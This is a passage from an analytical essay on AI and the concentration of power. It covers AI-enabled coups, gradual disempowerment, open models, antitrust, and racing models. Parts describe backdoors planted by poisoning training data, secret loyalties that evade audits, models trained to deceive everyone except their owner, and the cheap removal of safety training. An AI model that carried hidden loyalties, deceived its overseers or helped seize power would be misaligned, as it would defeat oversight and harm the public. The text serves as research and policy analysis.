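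Some of the necessary capabilities already exist. Models have found unknown software flaws and broken into real companies' systems. Davidson also recalls a University of Zurich experiment in which AI posted arguments on a Reddit debating forum, without the members knowing it was AI, and ranked close to the most persuasive one percent of human users.

The evidence on secret loyalties, where a model covertly favours a particular party, is mixed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish them from backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Backdoors are already feasible. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to put one into models of very different sizes. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first research models with a narrow secret loyalty,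 one that operates only in limited circumstances. Audits that test only a model's outward behaviour can miss such a loyalty.

Reeves's machines would need much more than a backdoor, which activates only on a set trigger. A fully loyal system would have to recognise for itself what would help its master, even in situations nobody had planned for, and hide its loyalty for years. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to do this, though they think models may acquire them in the near future.

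### Few projects, or few people inside a project

Exclusive access could arise because only one or two projects remain at the frontier. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. A project whose AI speeds up its own research might get far ahead of the others, or a government might merge all the projects. The leading project could then stay ahead for longer by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on its rivals or sabotaging them.

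Exclusive control could also arise inside a project, even if the project has many rivals. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, many employees of AI companies could use the newest models with few safeguards, some months before the public got a more restricted version. If AI replaces the researchers, most of those employees will be gone. Security rules may exclude many of those who remain, and there are good reasons to keep a model that can design weapons away from most of the staff. But a chief executive could demand an exemption on the grounds that he needs the model for his work, and a president could demand one in the name of national security. Restricting access within a company can therefore leave one person with access that everyone else lacks.

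This kind of concentration depends on how many people can use the best models without restrictions, which market share does not measure. Suppose that five equally good developers compete on price, but at each of them only three executives have unrestricted access to the best model. An antitrust authority would see a healthy market, even though fifteen people had abilities that nobody else could match. The five companies might still monitor one another, but inside each company, no colleague would be able to notice a plot. A sole developer could be safer in this respect if thousands of its employees, as well as outside auditors, used its best model. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed central project might even lower the risk compared with the weak checks of 2025, but that he would prefer several well-regulated projects.

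Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing even dangerous abilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors, the executive and the legislature. Terrorists would still have no access, and no single person would have sole access.

### Power without a coup

A dominant developer might gain political power without breaking any law. Korinek and Vipra think that if AI could perform any cognitive task, those who controlled a concentrated AI market would probably gain unprecedented social and political power.

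A company can turn market power into political power when others depend on it. *Artificial Intelligence* traces this idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who described in 1945 how a large state can steer its trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their reliance on it. Businesses and public services that have rebuilt their work around one developer's models would be in a similar position. A developer can also grant favours. Korinek and Vipra give the early example of OpenAI letting Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. A company that hopes for such a favour, or fears losing one, has a reason not to oppose the developer in public, and a government that could not pay pensions without the developer's models would have a much stronger reason.

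The developer can also spend its profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence government policy and cultural attitudes. An AI company can influence opinion more directly, through the answers its products give people. Davidson says Elon Musk has altered the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, so that it promotes political views Musk likes.

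Users depend on an AI company only to the extent that leaving it is difficult. Korinek and Vipra saw little cause for concern if competition stayed as fierce as it was in late 2024, but they worried about a market that had tipped towards one firm.

Kulveit and colleagues describe an even slower process, which they call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Workers have received about 60 percent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of that output, so businesses have had to serve people to make money. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and ordinary customers lose influence. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI profits, as rentier states rely on oil revenue. They could pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Elections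 might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians who voted on them.

Company owners and presidents might also lose control, because overruling AI that made faster and better decisions would put them at a disadvantage. Competition makes a coup harder but speeds up gradual disempowerment, because companies that insist on human judgement lose business to those that let AI decide.

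Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and so show a society drifting towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people facing such changes to organise, fight back and sometimes reverse them, though he argues only that the future has many more possible outcomes than steady decline, not that resistance would win. Kulveit and colleagues do anticipate resistance, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Jedlička's objection seems strongest in the early stages, while governments still need workers and soldiers.

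### Rivals, courts and machines that refuse

Many people doubt that any plotter could have AI that others lack, because the leading developers have usually been only months apart. Davidson and colleagues reply that a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap once AI does the research. Competing developers offer little protection against a president whose robots openly obey him, even without such a gap. They help most against AI that is secretly loyal to someone. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that two independent companies would provide much of the benefit, since each could examine the other's models, and one company's AI could have the power to shut down a robot run by the other's. This works only if the armed forces buy from both.

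A company also has to contend with the power of the state, which has an army, courts and police. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a good test of their relative power at present. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026).

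The following month an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges split two to one and that this case concerned a separate designation with a different legal basis. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer said it had completed about two-thirds of its move from Anthropic's systems to others, MeriTalk reported.

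The case should reassure anyone who fears a corporate coup, because a leading developer could not impose even two conditions on a customer. It is less reassuring for those who fear the government. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and nothing in the case resembles a coup. But a supplier's refusal is a weak check if the government can go to another supplier, whereas a general whose soldiers refuse an order cannot replace two-thirds of them by June. Competition between developers works in the government's favour here.

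Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, including orders to help with a coup, and it might refuse more reliably than people do. In Singh's account, soldiers give in because they see nobody else resisting, but a robot's refusal need not depend on what other robots do. However, whoever controls the training can also train the AI not to refuse. In a constitutional crisis it may be unclear which orders are legal, and much of the work of a coup, such as drafting a decree or compiling a list of names, looks like ordinary office work. Davidson thinks refusal alone may not be enough, because a plotter could succeed with 10 percent of the robots if the other 90 percent did nothing. Filan raises the opposite danger, that machines which always enforced the law would also crush justified rebellions, such as the American Revolution, which was illegal.

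Physical force takes time to build, and factories are hard to hide. These are serious problems for a chief executive trying to build a secret drone army, because the AI would have to design, supply and run a weapons industry before anyone intervened. They matter much less to someone who takes over weapons the state has already bought. Historically, a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep the other forces from intervening.

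A government may also be more likely than a company to seize power, and Davidson partly agrees. A company has exclusive access to its newest AI from the start, while a president would have to demand it. But a president can build a loyal army openly and claim a constitutional right to do so. A chief executive would have to hide the AI's loyalty to him for years, during which someone might expose it by testing an old copy of the model with a better method. The military will probably use many specialised systems too, and the company's AI would have to gain control of all of them without the contractors noticing. The chief executive would also have to be sure that a model trained to deceive everyone else is not deceiving him. Filan suggests that even a 5 percent chance of handing power to the AI itself should deter someone who already has a comfortable life.

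Davidson considers China and Russia especially vulnerable because their leaders already face few checks. For the United States, he guesses a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup and calls the figure "very made up". He assumes two doubtful steps with a 40 percent chance each, which multiply to 16 percent rather than 10, and then wonders whether he should go higher because a company and a president could each attempt a coup. He evidently takes the danger seriously, but his estimate is too rough for precise comparisons of risk.

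If heads of state are the ones more likely to seize power, it matters a great deal who enforces limits on access to AI. A company that withholds a model has exclusive access to it but no army. A government that takes over the leading developers to keep their models from terrorists would gain the companies' exclusive access while already having legal authority and armed force.

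## The case for more competitors: open models, public computing and antitrust

If the danger is that a few people will have AI nobody else can match, one remedy is to give many more people access to good AI. Two groups want this, though they often disagree. Advocates of openness want developers to publish their models so that anyone can study, run and change them. Antimonopolists want the state to stop large companies from using their control of chips, cloud computing or models to shut out rivals. Many advocates of openness distrust the regulators that antimonopolists depend on, while antimonopolists note that large companies tend to give models away when it suits their business.

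### Why publish a model

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made an early case for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail to make people safer and would concentrate power. He reasoned that a regulator can check whether a tutoring app is safe for its purpose, but a raw model can do almost anything, so the only way to guarantee its safety is to keep it from the public. The companies and officials who still had the full model would then hold whatever power it gave. Howard wanted the best models to be available to everyone, so that society could work out how to counter the harms. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, likewise argued from history that people should worry most about whoever controls a technology.

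Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, agrees in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he thinks this is a reason to have more good researchers working on the problem. He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

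Error correction is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to a model's weights, but a weaker one for publishing them. Outsiders find things that insiders miss, and some faults, such as a secret loyalty, are hard to find without the weights. Aviation is an awkward precedent for open models because it combines outside scrutiny with restricted use. Investigators publish what they learn from crashes and regulators examine aircraft they did not build, yet nobody may fly an airliner without a licence. A developer could allow similar scrutiny by giving its weights to a few dozen independent laboratories, without publishing them.

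Open models also limit the power of the companies that sell closed ones. A hospital that can switch to an open model, even a somewhat worse one, is less vulnerable to a supplier's terms. A government order like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 would also have little effect on a model that people had already downloaded. There is also an economic argument for open models. As Korinek and Vipra point out, one person's use of a finished model leaves no less of it for anyone else, so any price above zero excludes people who could have benefited without taking anything from others.

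The supply of open models is less secure than it sounds. Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earns its money from advertising, and it can stop whenever its interests change. Llama's licence also excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so the firms best able to challenge Meta, including rival social networks, could not use the model freely.

Konwinski's main complaint is about legitimacy. Anthropic had adopted a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be using it to train competing AI systems. Researchers objected, and the company reversed course. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was Anthropic's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". He says good intentions are no substitute for a system of government.

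This complaint is fair, but it also applies to open developers. A company that publishes a powerful model makes a decision on everyone's behalf, and it cannot reverse that decision a few weeks later. If the issue is who has the right to decide, the argument supports public rules about releases, which might sometimes forbid them.

### How much risk an open model adds

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues tried to make this dispute more precise in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed estimating an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst starts with a specific threat, such as phishing emails, and works out how much harm it already causes and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, and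 assesses how hard the extra harm would be to defend against.

Suppose an attacker succeeds 5 percent of the time with existing tools and 6 percent of the time with a new open model. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point. Testing only the new model would give a figure of 6 percent and make the release look far more dangerous than it was. Similarly, showing that a model can explain how to grow a pathogen is little evidence of added risk if a library has the same explanation. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most had left out some part of the comparison between open models and what was already available.

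The marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing tools such as search engines, varies by harm. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence that open models had made it easier to attack software, but considerable evidence that open image generators had made it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people. Their finding about software is now out of date. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which no search engine can do, so an open model of the same ability released in April 2026 would have had a large marginal risk.

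Marginal risk can mislead when developers release models one after another. If ten releases each add one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, and each developer compares its model only with the previous one, every release looks harmless while the attacker's success rate rises from 5 to 15 percent. Regulators could avoid this by comparing every release with the level of risk on a fixed date. A developer may also argue that a competitor will publish an equivalent model in six months, so its release adds only six months of risk. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the model comes out as early as the least cautious developer wants.

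### Copies that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them once they are released. The publisher can issue a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one and can remove its safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat with a single graphics chip and less than $200.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of the training data. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. They could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. Filtering would probably work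 less well against hacking, which relies on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

Hosted models are not secure either, since users find ways around safeguards and thieves may steal weights. But their owners can block new kinds of attack as they appear. Attackers often learn to get more out of a model after its release, and an estimate of marginal risk made on the day of publication will not include those later gains. A developer can delay publication but cannot undo it. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when a model has a dangerous ability that no downloadable model has, but it achieves very little when the model only matches what people can already download.

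### A research commons

Konwinski supports openness, but not unconditionally. He proposes a research commons, an institution that would let leading researchers from many organisations work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. It would need frontier-scale compute, access to the best existing models, skilled staff and operational support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Its researchers could publish their findings and start companies based on them.

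He takes the internet as his precedent. Telecommunications and computing companies had strong reasons to build closed networks, but Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. People went on to build whole industries on these technologies without needing anyone's permission.

The comparison with open protocols has two weaknesses. First, a protocol is an agreement about how computers exchange data and costs very little to follow, whereas Konwinski himself puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. Second, open protocols did not stop a few companies from dominating search, online shopping and social media. Scholars at a Washington panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) warned that AI could go through the same cycle of consolidation.

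The commons would also be small. In 2023 a US government task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a shared national AI research resource. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were nearly four times as large in three months of 2026. Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards new designs, safety methods and tests that the companies overlook. That seems a reasonable hope for research, but such a commons would be a source of independent expertise and only a weak competitor.

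Another problem with public computing is that governments usually buy it from the companies whose power they want to reduce. The Dutch research group SOMO warned that billions of euros in European support for local AI could reinforce American dominance (Euronews, 2025). A publicly funded laboratory that rents an American cloud and runs Nvidia chips no longer needs a private model developer, but it still depends on the cloud provider and Nvidia.

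### How the owner of one layer can shut out others

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the industry into layers. Chip makers supply cloud companies, which rent computing power to model developers, which sell application makers access to their models. A company is vertically integrated if it operates in more than one layer. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and puts it into Gmail and Search.

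Some layers are much easier for newcomers to enter than others. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 ranked among the top three models, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter. Chips are much less open. An earlier version of their paper cited a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips that most developers use. Cloud computing falls in between. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, told the Washington panel that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have better access to data, customers and talent than cloud rivals such as Oracle and CoreWeave.

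Vertical integration can benefit customers. If a dominant chip maker and a dominant cloud company each add a large profit margin, the customer pays both, whereas a single company that owned the two would often earn more by charging less and selling more. It could also design its chips and models to suit each other. But integration risks foreclosure, in which the owner of one layer uses it to weaken or exclude rivals in another.

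In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf from Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company about to join a rival. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes this as a dominant supplier using a kill switch against a competitor, since Anthropic sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. Many other firms are in Windsurf's position. Nine in ten companies in one 2025 intake of the start-up programme Y Combinator had built their business around AI, and nearly all depended on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

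A developer profits from cutting off a customer only if enough of that customer's users move to the developer's own product. Suppose it earns $1 million a year from selling model access to a coding start-up, and would earn $5 million if all of the start-up's users moved to its own tool. It gains from the cut-off if more than a fifth of them move. Many will if its model is clearly the best, but hardly any will if the start-up can switch to an equally good model from another developer. After Windsurf was cut off, it could still offer its users models from OpenAI and Google, which limited the damage. Such foreclosure becomes much more dangerous as the number of good suppliers falls.

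A company can also use a scarce product to sell a less popular one. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, says US officials are looking into whether Nvidia offers larger allocations of its chips to customers who also buy its networking equipment and Groq processors. A cloud company could similarly give its own AI products cheaper or earlier access to computing power, which worries Gail Slater, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

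Applications may become the most valuable layer to control. Since the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents, which shop, book and send messages for their users. Colville's *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026) summarises the argument of the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that one or a few companies could come to stand between people and almost everything they do online. Such a company could charge shops a high commission, favour partners and advertisers, or influence which news people see. Google already has an advantage that no start-up can copy, because it owns 29 products around its assistant, including Android, Gmail and Maps, and many of them share data with the assistant or steer people towards it.

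Bostoen and Krämer's *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* distinguishes two dangers. The owner of an operating system might shut out other companies' agents, or an agent might become so popular that its owner can shut out shops and websites. Regulators who fix the first by helping independent agents could therefore help create the second.

### What regulators could do

Under merger control, an authority reviews a purchase before it closes and can seek to block it or attach conditions, which is much easier than breaking up a company later. The biggest current case is Nvidia's agreement in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department wants to know whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia has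 promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Advocates of openness and antimonopolists have the same interest in the case of Hugging Face, where developers publish and find open models. A published model is of little use to people who cannot find it or lack the hardware to run it. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes the concern that developers on the platform could become tied to CUDA, software that works only with Nvidia's chips. Ten civil society organisations have urged European authorities to investigate, because Europe might replace dependence on a few closed models with dependence on one chip maker.

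The European Commission may not be able to review the deal under its ordinary rules. At least two of the companies in a merger must normally have EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million. The Commission did review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that also fell below the threshold, but Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to do so. A court is due to rule in December 2026.

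Companies can also get many of the benefits of a merger without merging. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection AI $650 million for a licence and hired its co-founders and most of its staff, an arrangement that Korinek and Vipra call an "acquisition-by-proxy". The Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured its $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq to avoid a review. A broader inquiry into Nvidia's investments and sales practices began under President Biden and continues under President Trump. France is also investigating Nvidia, and the US Federal Trade Commission is reportedly looking into Arm, which licenses processor designs to companies it also competes with. None of these inquiries has yet established that anyone broke the law.

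Structural separation forbids a company that owns one layer from operating in another. Unlike merger control, it can reach a company that built every layer itself, as Google largely did. A 1906 US law barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, since a railway with its own coal mine could refuse wagons to other mines. A similar rule for AI might stop cloud companies from owning model developers. It would remove their motive to shut out rival developers, so regulators would not have to police each contract. But Anthropic and OpenAI funded much of their growth with money from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If separation had ruled out those investments, Google might now have fewer serious competitors in models.

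A non-discrimination duty would limit what companies may do without breaking them up. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar developers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, from cutting off a customer because it competes with them, and from using customers' data to copy their products. Railway, telegraph and telephone companies had to accept similar duties. The rule would have protected Windsurf. Enforcing it against subtler conduct would be harder, because a customer may never find out that it is getting slightly worse answers.

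The duty could also conflict with safety. Anthropic gives vetted defenders a version of its model with looser limits and refuses that version to others. Most people would want this kind of discrimination, and the word "unjust" leaves room for it, but somebody has to decide whether a refusal is about safety or competition. A developer should at least have to tell a customer why it refused, and an outside body should be able to check the reason. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, by Sally Hubbard, proposes a related duty for agents to either work on behalf of their users or make clear that they work for a company.

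Interoperability rules make it easier to switch providers. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes several on the large platforms it designates as "gatekeepers". According to *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, an operating-system owner must let users uninstall an agent unless it is essential, and must give other companies' agents the same access to hardware and software features as its own. In some cases it must also show users a screen for choosing between agents. The act covers cloud services but not foundation models. The European Commission recently decided against extending it to generative AI services, and the Open Markets Institute has criticised the Commission for failing to adapt the law to new threats.

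Software can also make it easier to combine models from different suppliers. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes routers that send each request to whichever of thousands of models would handle it best, with separate "judge" models to assess those models. A small developer could then win business in law or medicine without building a model that does everything. Several of the paper's authors work for Martian, which develops such routers. Whoever owned a popular router would also become a gatekeeper.

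Most of these remedies are slow. In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. Competition cases often take years, while a model may be obsolete within months. This favours rules that apply before any abuse occurs, although regulators who write them early have to guess which layer will matter most.

### What a bust would do

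The number of competitors could also fall quickly if the investment boom ended. West (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion that year. Morgan Stanley analysts projected that Big Tech would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028, twice the cash it would generate.

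Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026) warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railways consolidated after a financial panic in 1873, and within about three decades two-thirds of the country's track was in the hands of just seven financial groups, according to CITP Blog's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

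A start-up that loses money every month needs new investors, and in a crash it may find none, while a company with a profitable search engine or online shop can wait and then buy its rivals cheaply. Merger law is also weaker then, because American and European authorities may allow an otherwise illegal purchase if the target is about to fail and no other buyer would harm competition less.

A crash could also hurt the large companies, which are doing much of the borrowing. Unused data centres would make compute cheaper for newcomers, and open-weight models would still work if their developers went bankrupt. The CITP Blog post mentions this last possibility but argues that the conditions that spread the benefits of earlier booms are missing this time.

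*After the AI Crash* (2026) argues that Congress should prepare reforms before a crash, because afterward it will rush to act and shelve anything that takes time to design. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare to refuse demands for a rescue. If the government did rescue a large AI company, it could attach conditions such as separation or open access, but only if someone had already worked them out.

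### Power that more competitors would leave in place

More competitors would make each developer easier to replace and less likely to have AI that nobody else could match. They would do much less to limit exclusive access to AI inside each company. They also wouldn't help much if all the developers bought their chips from Nvidia, because Nvidia could favour some of them over others.

More competition would do least to limit the state's power over AI. The US government's directive of June 2026 went to one company, but a government could send the same directive to ten. Adding another American developer does not change what a president can order, and it makes a refusal like Anthropic's to the Pentagon easier to get around. Colville recognises part of this problem when he warns of control by a few private firms "or states with influence over them". Some people want government to own shares in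 AI companies, a proposal that Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls "fundamentally unworkable". Government ownership would also give the state another way to direct several companies at once.

Competitors abroad are a better check on a government than domestic ones, because it cannot command them. Open-weight models also help, because copies in other countries are out of its reach and copies at home are hard to find. But running them at scale takes data centres, which a government can seize. A research commons that relied mainly on public money would be even more exposed, because the government could cut its budget without winning a court case. Konwinski's plan to also raise money from philanthropists and industry would reduce that threat, although some of the donors might be the companies the commons is supposed to balance.

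## The case that competition makes dangerous technology more dangerous

More competition leaves each developer with less power over everyone else, but it may also make developers less careful. Testing a model takes time, and a developer that spends three extra months testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. If every developer cuts its precautions because its rivals might do the same, they can all end up taking risks that none would have taken alone. Several economists and philosophers have modelled this race to the bottom, and their results differ mainly because they assume different things about what a company gains by finishing first and what it loses in a disaster.

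### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

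A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same s, so that each wins with probability 1/n, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Whatever its best rival's skill, the team has an ε/m chance of losing by less than ε without the cut, and in those cases the cut turns the loss into a win. A win is worth s to the team on average, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/m. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the probability of disaster by ε, which lowers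 the team's expected payoff by ε/n.

The team keeps cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It stops when se/m = 1/n, so s = m/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

The paper's general formula for the probability of disaster is 1 − m/(ne), where n is the number of teams and m/(ne) is the safety they choose, up to a maximum of 1. With m = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 1/5, which raises it to 80 percent. With e = 0.4, m/(ne) is 1.25 for two teams, so they take every precaution and there is no risk. A third team raises the chance of disaster to 17 percent, and five teams raise it to 50 percent.

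The effect of the number of teams therefore depends on how much they mind losing. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.1 would all choose complete safety. Skill matters too. If m is 2, two bitter enemies also take every precaution, because skimping on safety helps them much less than skill does.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own skill, or if everyone knows everyone's. With m = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

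| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's skill, including their own. When all skills are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety of at most Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, its safety is 0.1, which is a 90 percent chance of disaster. When teams know only their own skill, weak teams take the big risks because they know they will probably lose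 otherwise.

The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know is too strong. In the last row of the table, publishing everyone's skill is safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, m is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and all five are unlikely to be weak.

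The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others, that only the winner's AI matters, and that the race ends as soon as that AI exists. It includes no customers, courts or governments that punish carelessness. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although an AI that follows instructions reliably may be easier to sell. All the teams have the same enmity, a simplification that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has measured m or e for real AI companies, so the 80 percent figure illustrates how a race could become dangerous but does not estimate how dangerous the present one is.

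### Patent races and slow monopolists

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) presents an economic model of a race in which several firms pay for research towards the same invention. A firm that spends more is likely to finish sooner, and the first to finish gets all the profit. Loury concluded that each firm spends more than is best for society, and that too many firms may join the race.

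Firms racing for a patent overspend because each one spends partly to take the prize from a rival. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and two firms each have an even chance of winning it. One of them can spend $8 million to speed up its work by a few weeks, which raises its chance to 60 percent. The firm spends the money because the better odds are worth $10 million to it. But the other firm's expected winnings fall by $10 million, and society gets only a slightly earlier invention for the $8 million. If the other firm then does the same, the odds go back to even.

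Whether each firm spends more or less as rivals join depends on how firms pay for research. In Loury's version they pay at the start, and each spends less. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure And Innovation A Reformulation* (1980), they pay as they go until one of them wins, and each spends more as rivals join. In both versions, more rivals bring the invention sooner. The overspending depends on the winner taking everything, so firms may not overspend if losers can profit by imitating the winner. This qualification is important for AI, where rivals have often matched a leading model within months.

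Economists have also disagreed for decades about whether monopolies slow innovation. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that they do, because a monopolist's new product replaces profits it already has. If the old product earns $60 million a year and a better one would earn $100 million, the monopolist gains only $40 million by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. Joseph Schumpeter had taken the opposite view in 1942. He thought large firms were better able to pay for research, and that the hope of a temporary monopoly made the expense worthwhile.

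In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied a large sample of British firms and found an inverted U, in which patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argued that firms level with their rivals innovate to get ahead, while a firm far behind may give up because fierce competition would leave it little profit even if it caught up. The leading AI developers are fairly close together, so by this reasoning competition probably makes them innovate faster.

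If speed makes a technology dangerous, the monopolist's reluctance to innovate becomes an advantage, although Arrow, Schumpeter and Aghion all treat faster innovation as good. Suppose Arrow's two firms could each spend a year on tests that would remove a 5 percent chance of a disaster, and that the disaster would destroy a business worth $1 billion. The tests would save either firm an expected $50 million. The monopolist would run them because waiting would cost it only $40 million, while the newcomer would lose $100 million by waiting and so would launch at once, even without considering that somebody else might launch first.

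A monopolist can be this relaxed only if it is secure from new competitors. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that a monopolist facing possible entrants will outspend them on research to keep them out. A slow monopolist also delays useful inventions, including better defences. The example also depends on the disaster ruining the monopolist itself. If the same disaster destroyed $1 billion of other people's property and the firm paid nothing, neither firm would run the tests.

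### Moving too fast without a rival

Acemoglu and Lensman examine what happens when a company does not pay for all the harm it causes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology has a disastrous use. If a disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Schools that rely on language models, for instance, might be unable to give them up even after learning that students were worse off.

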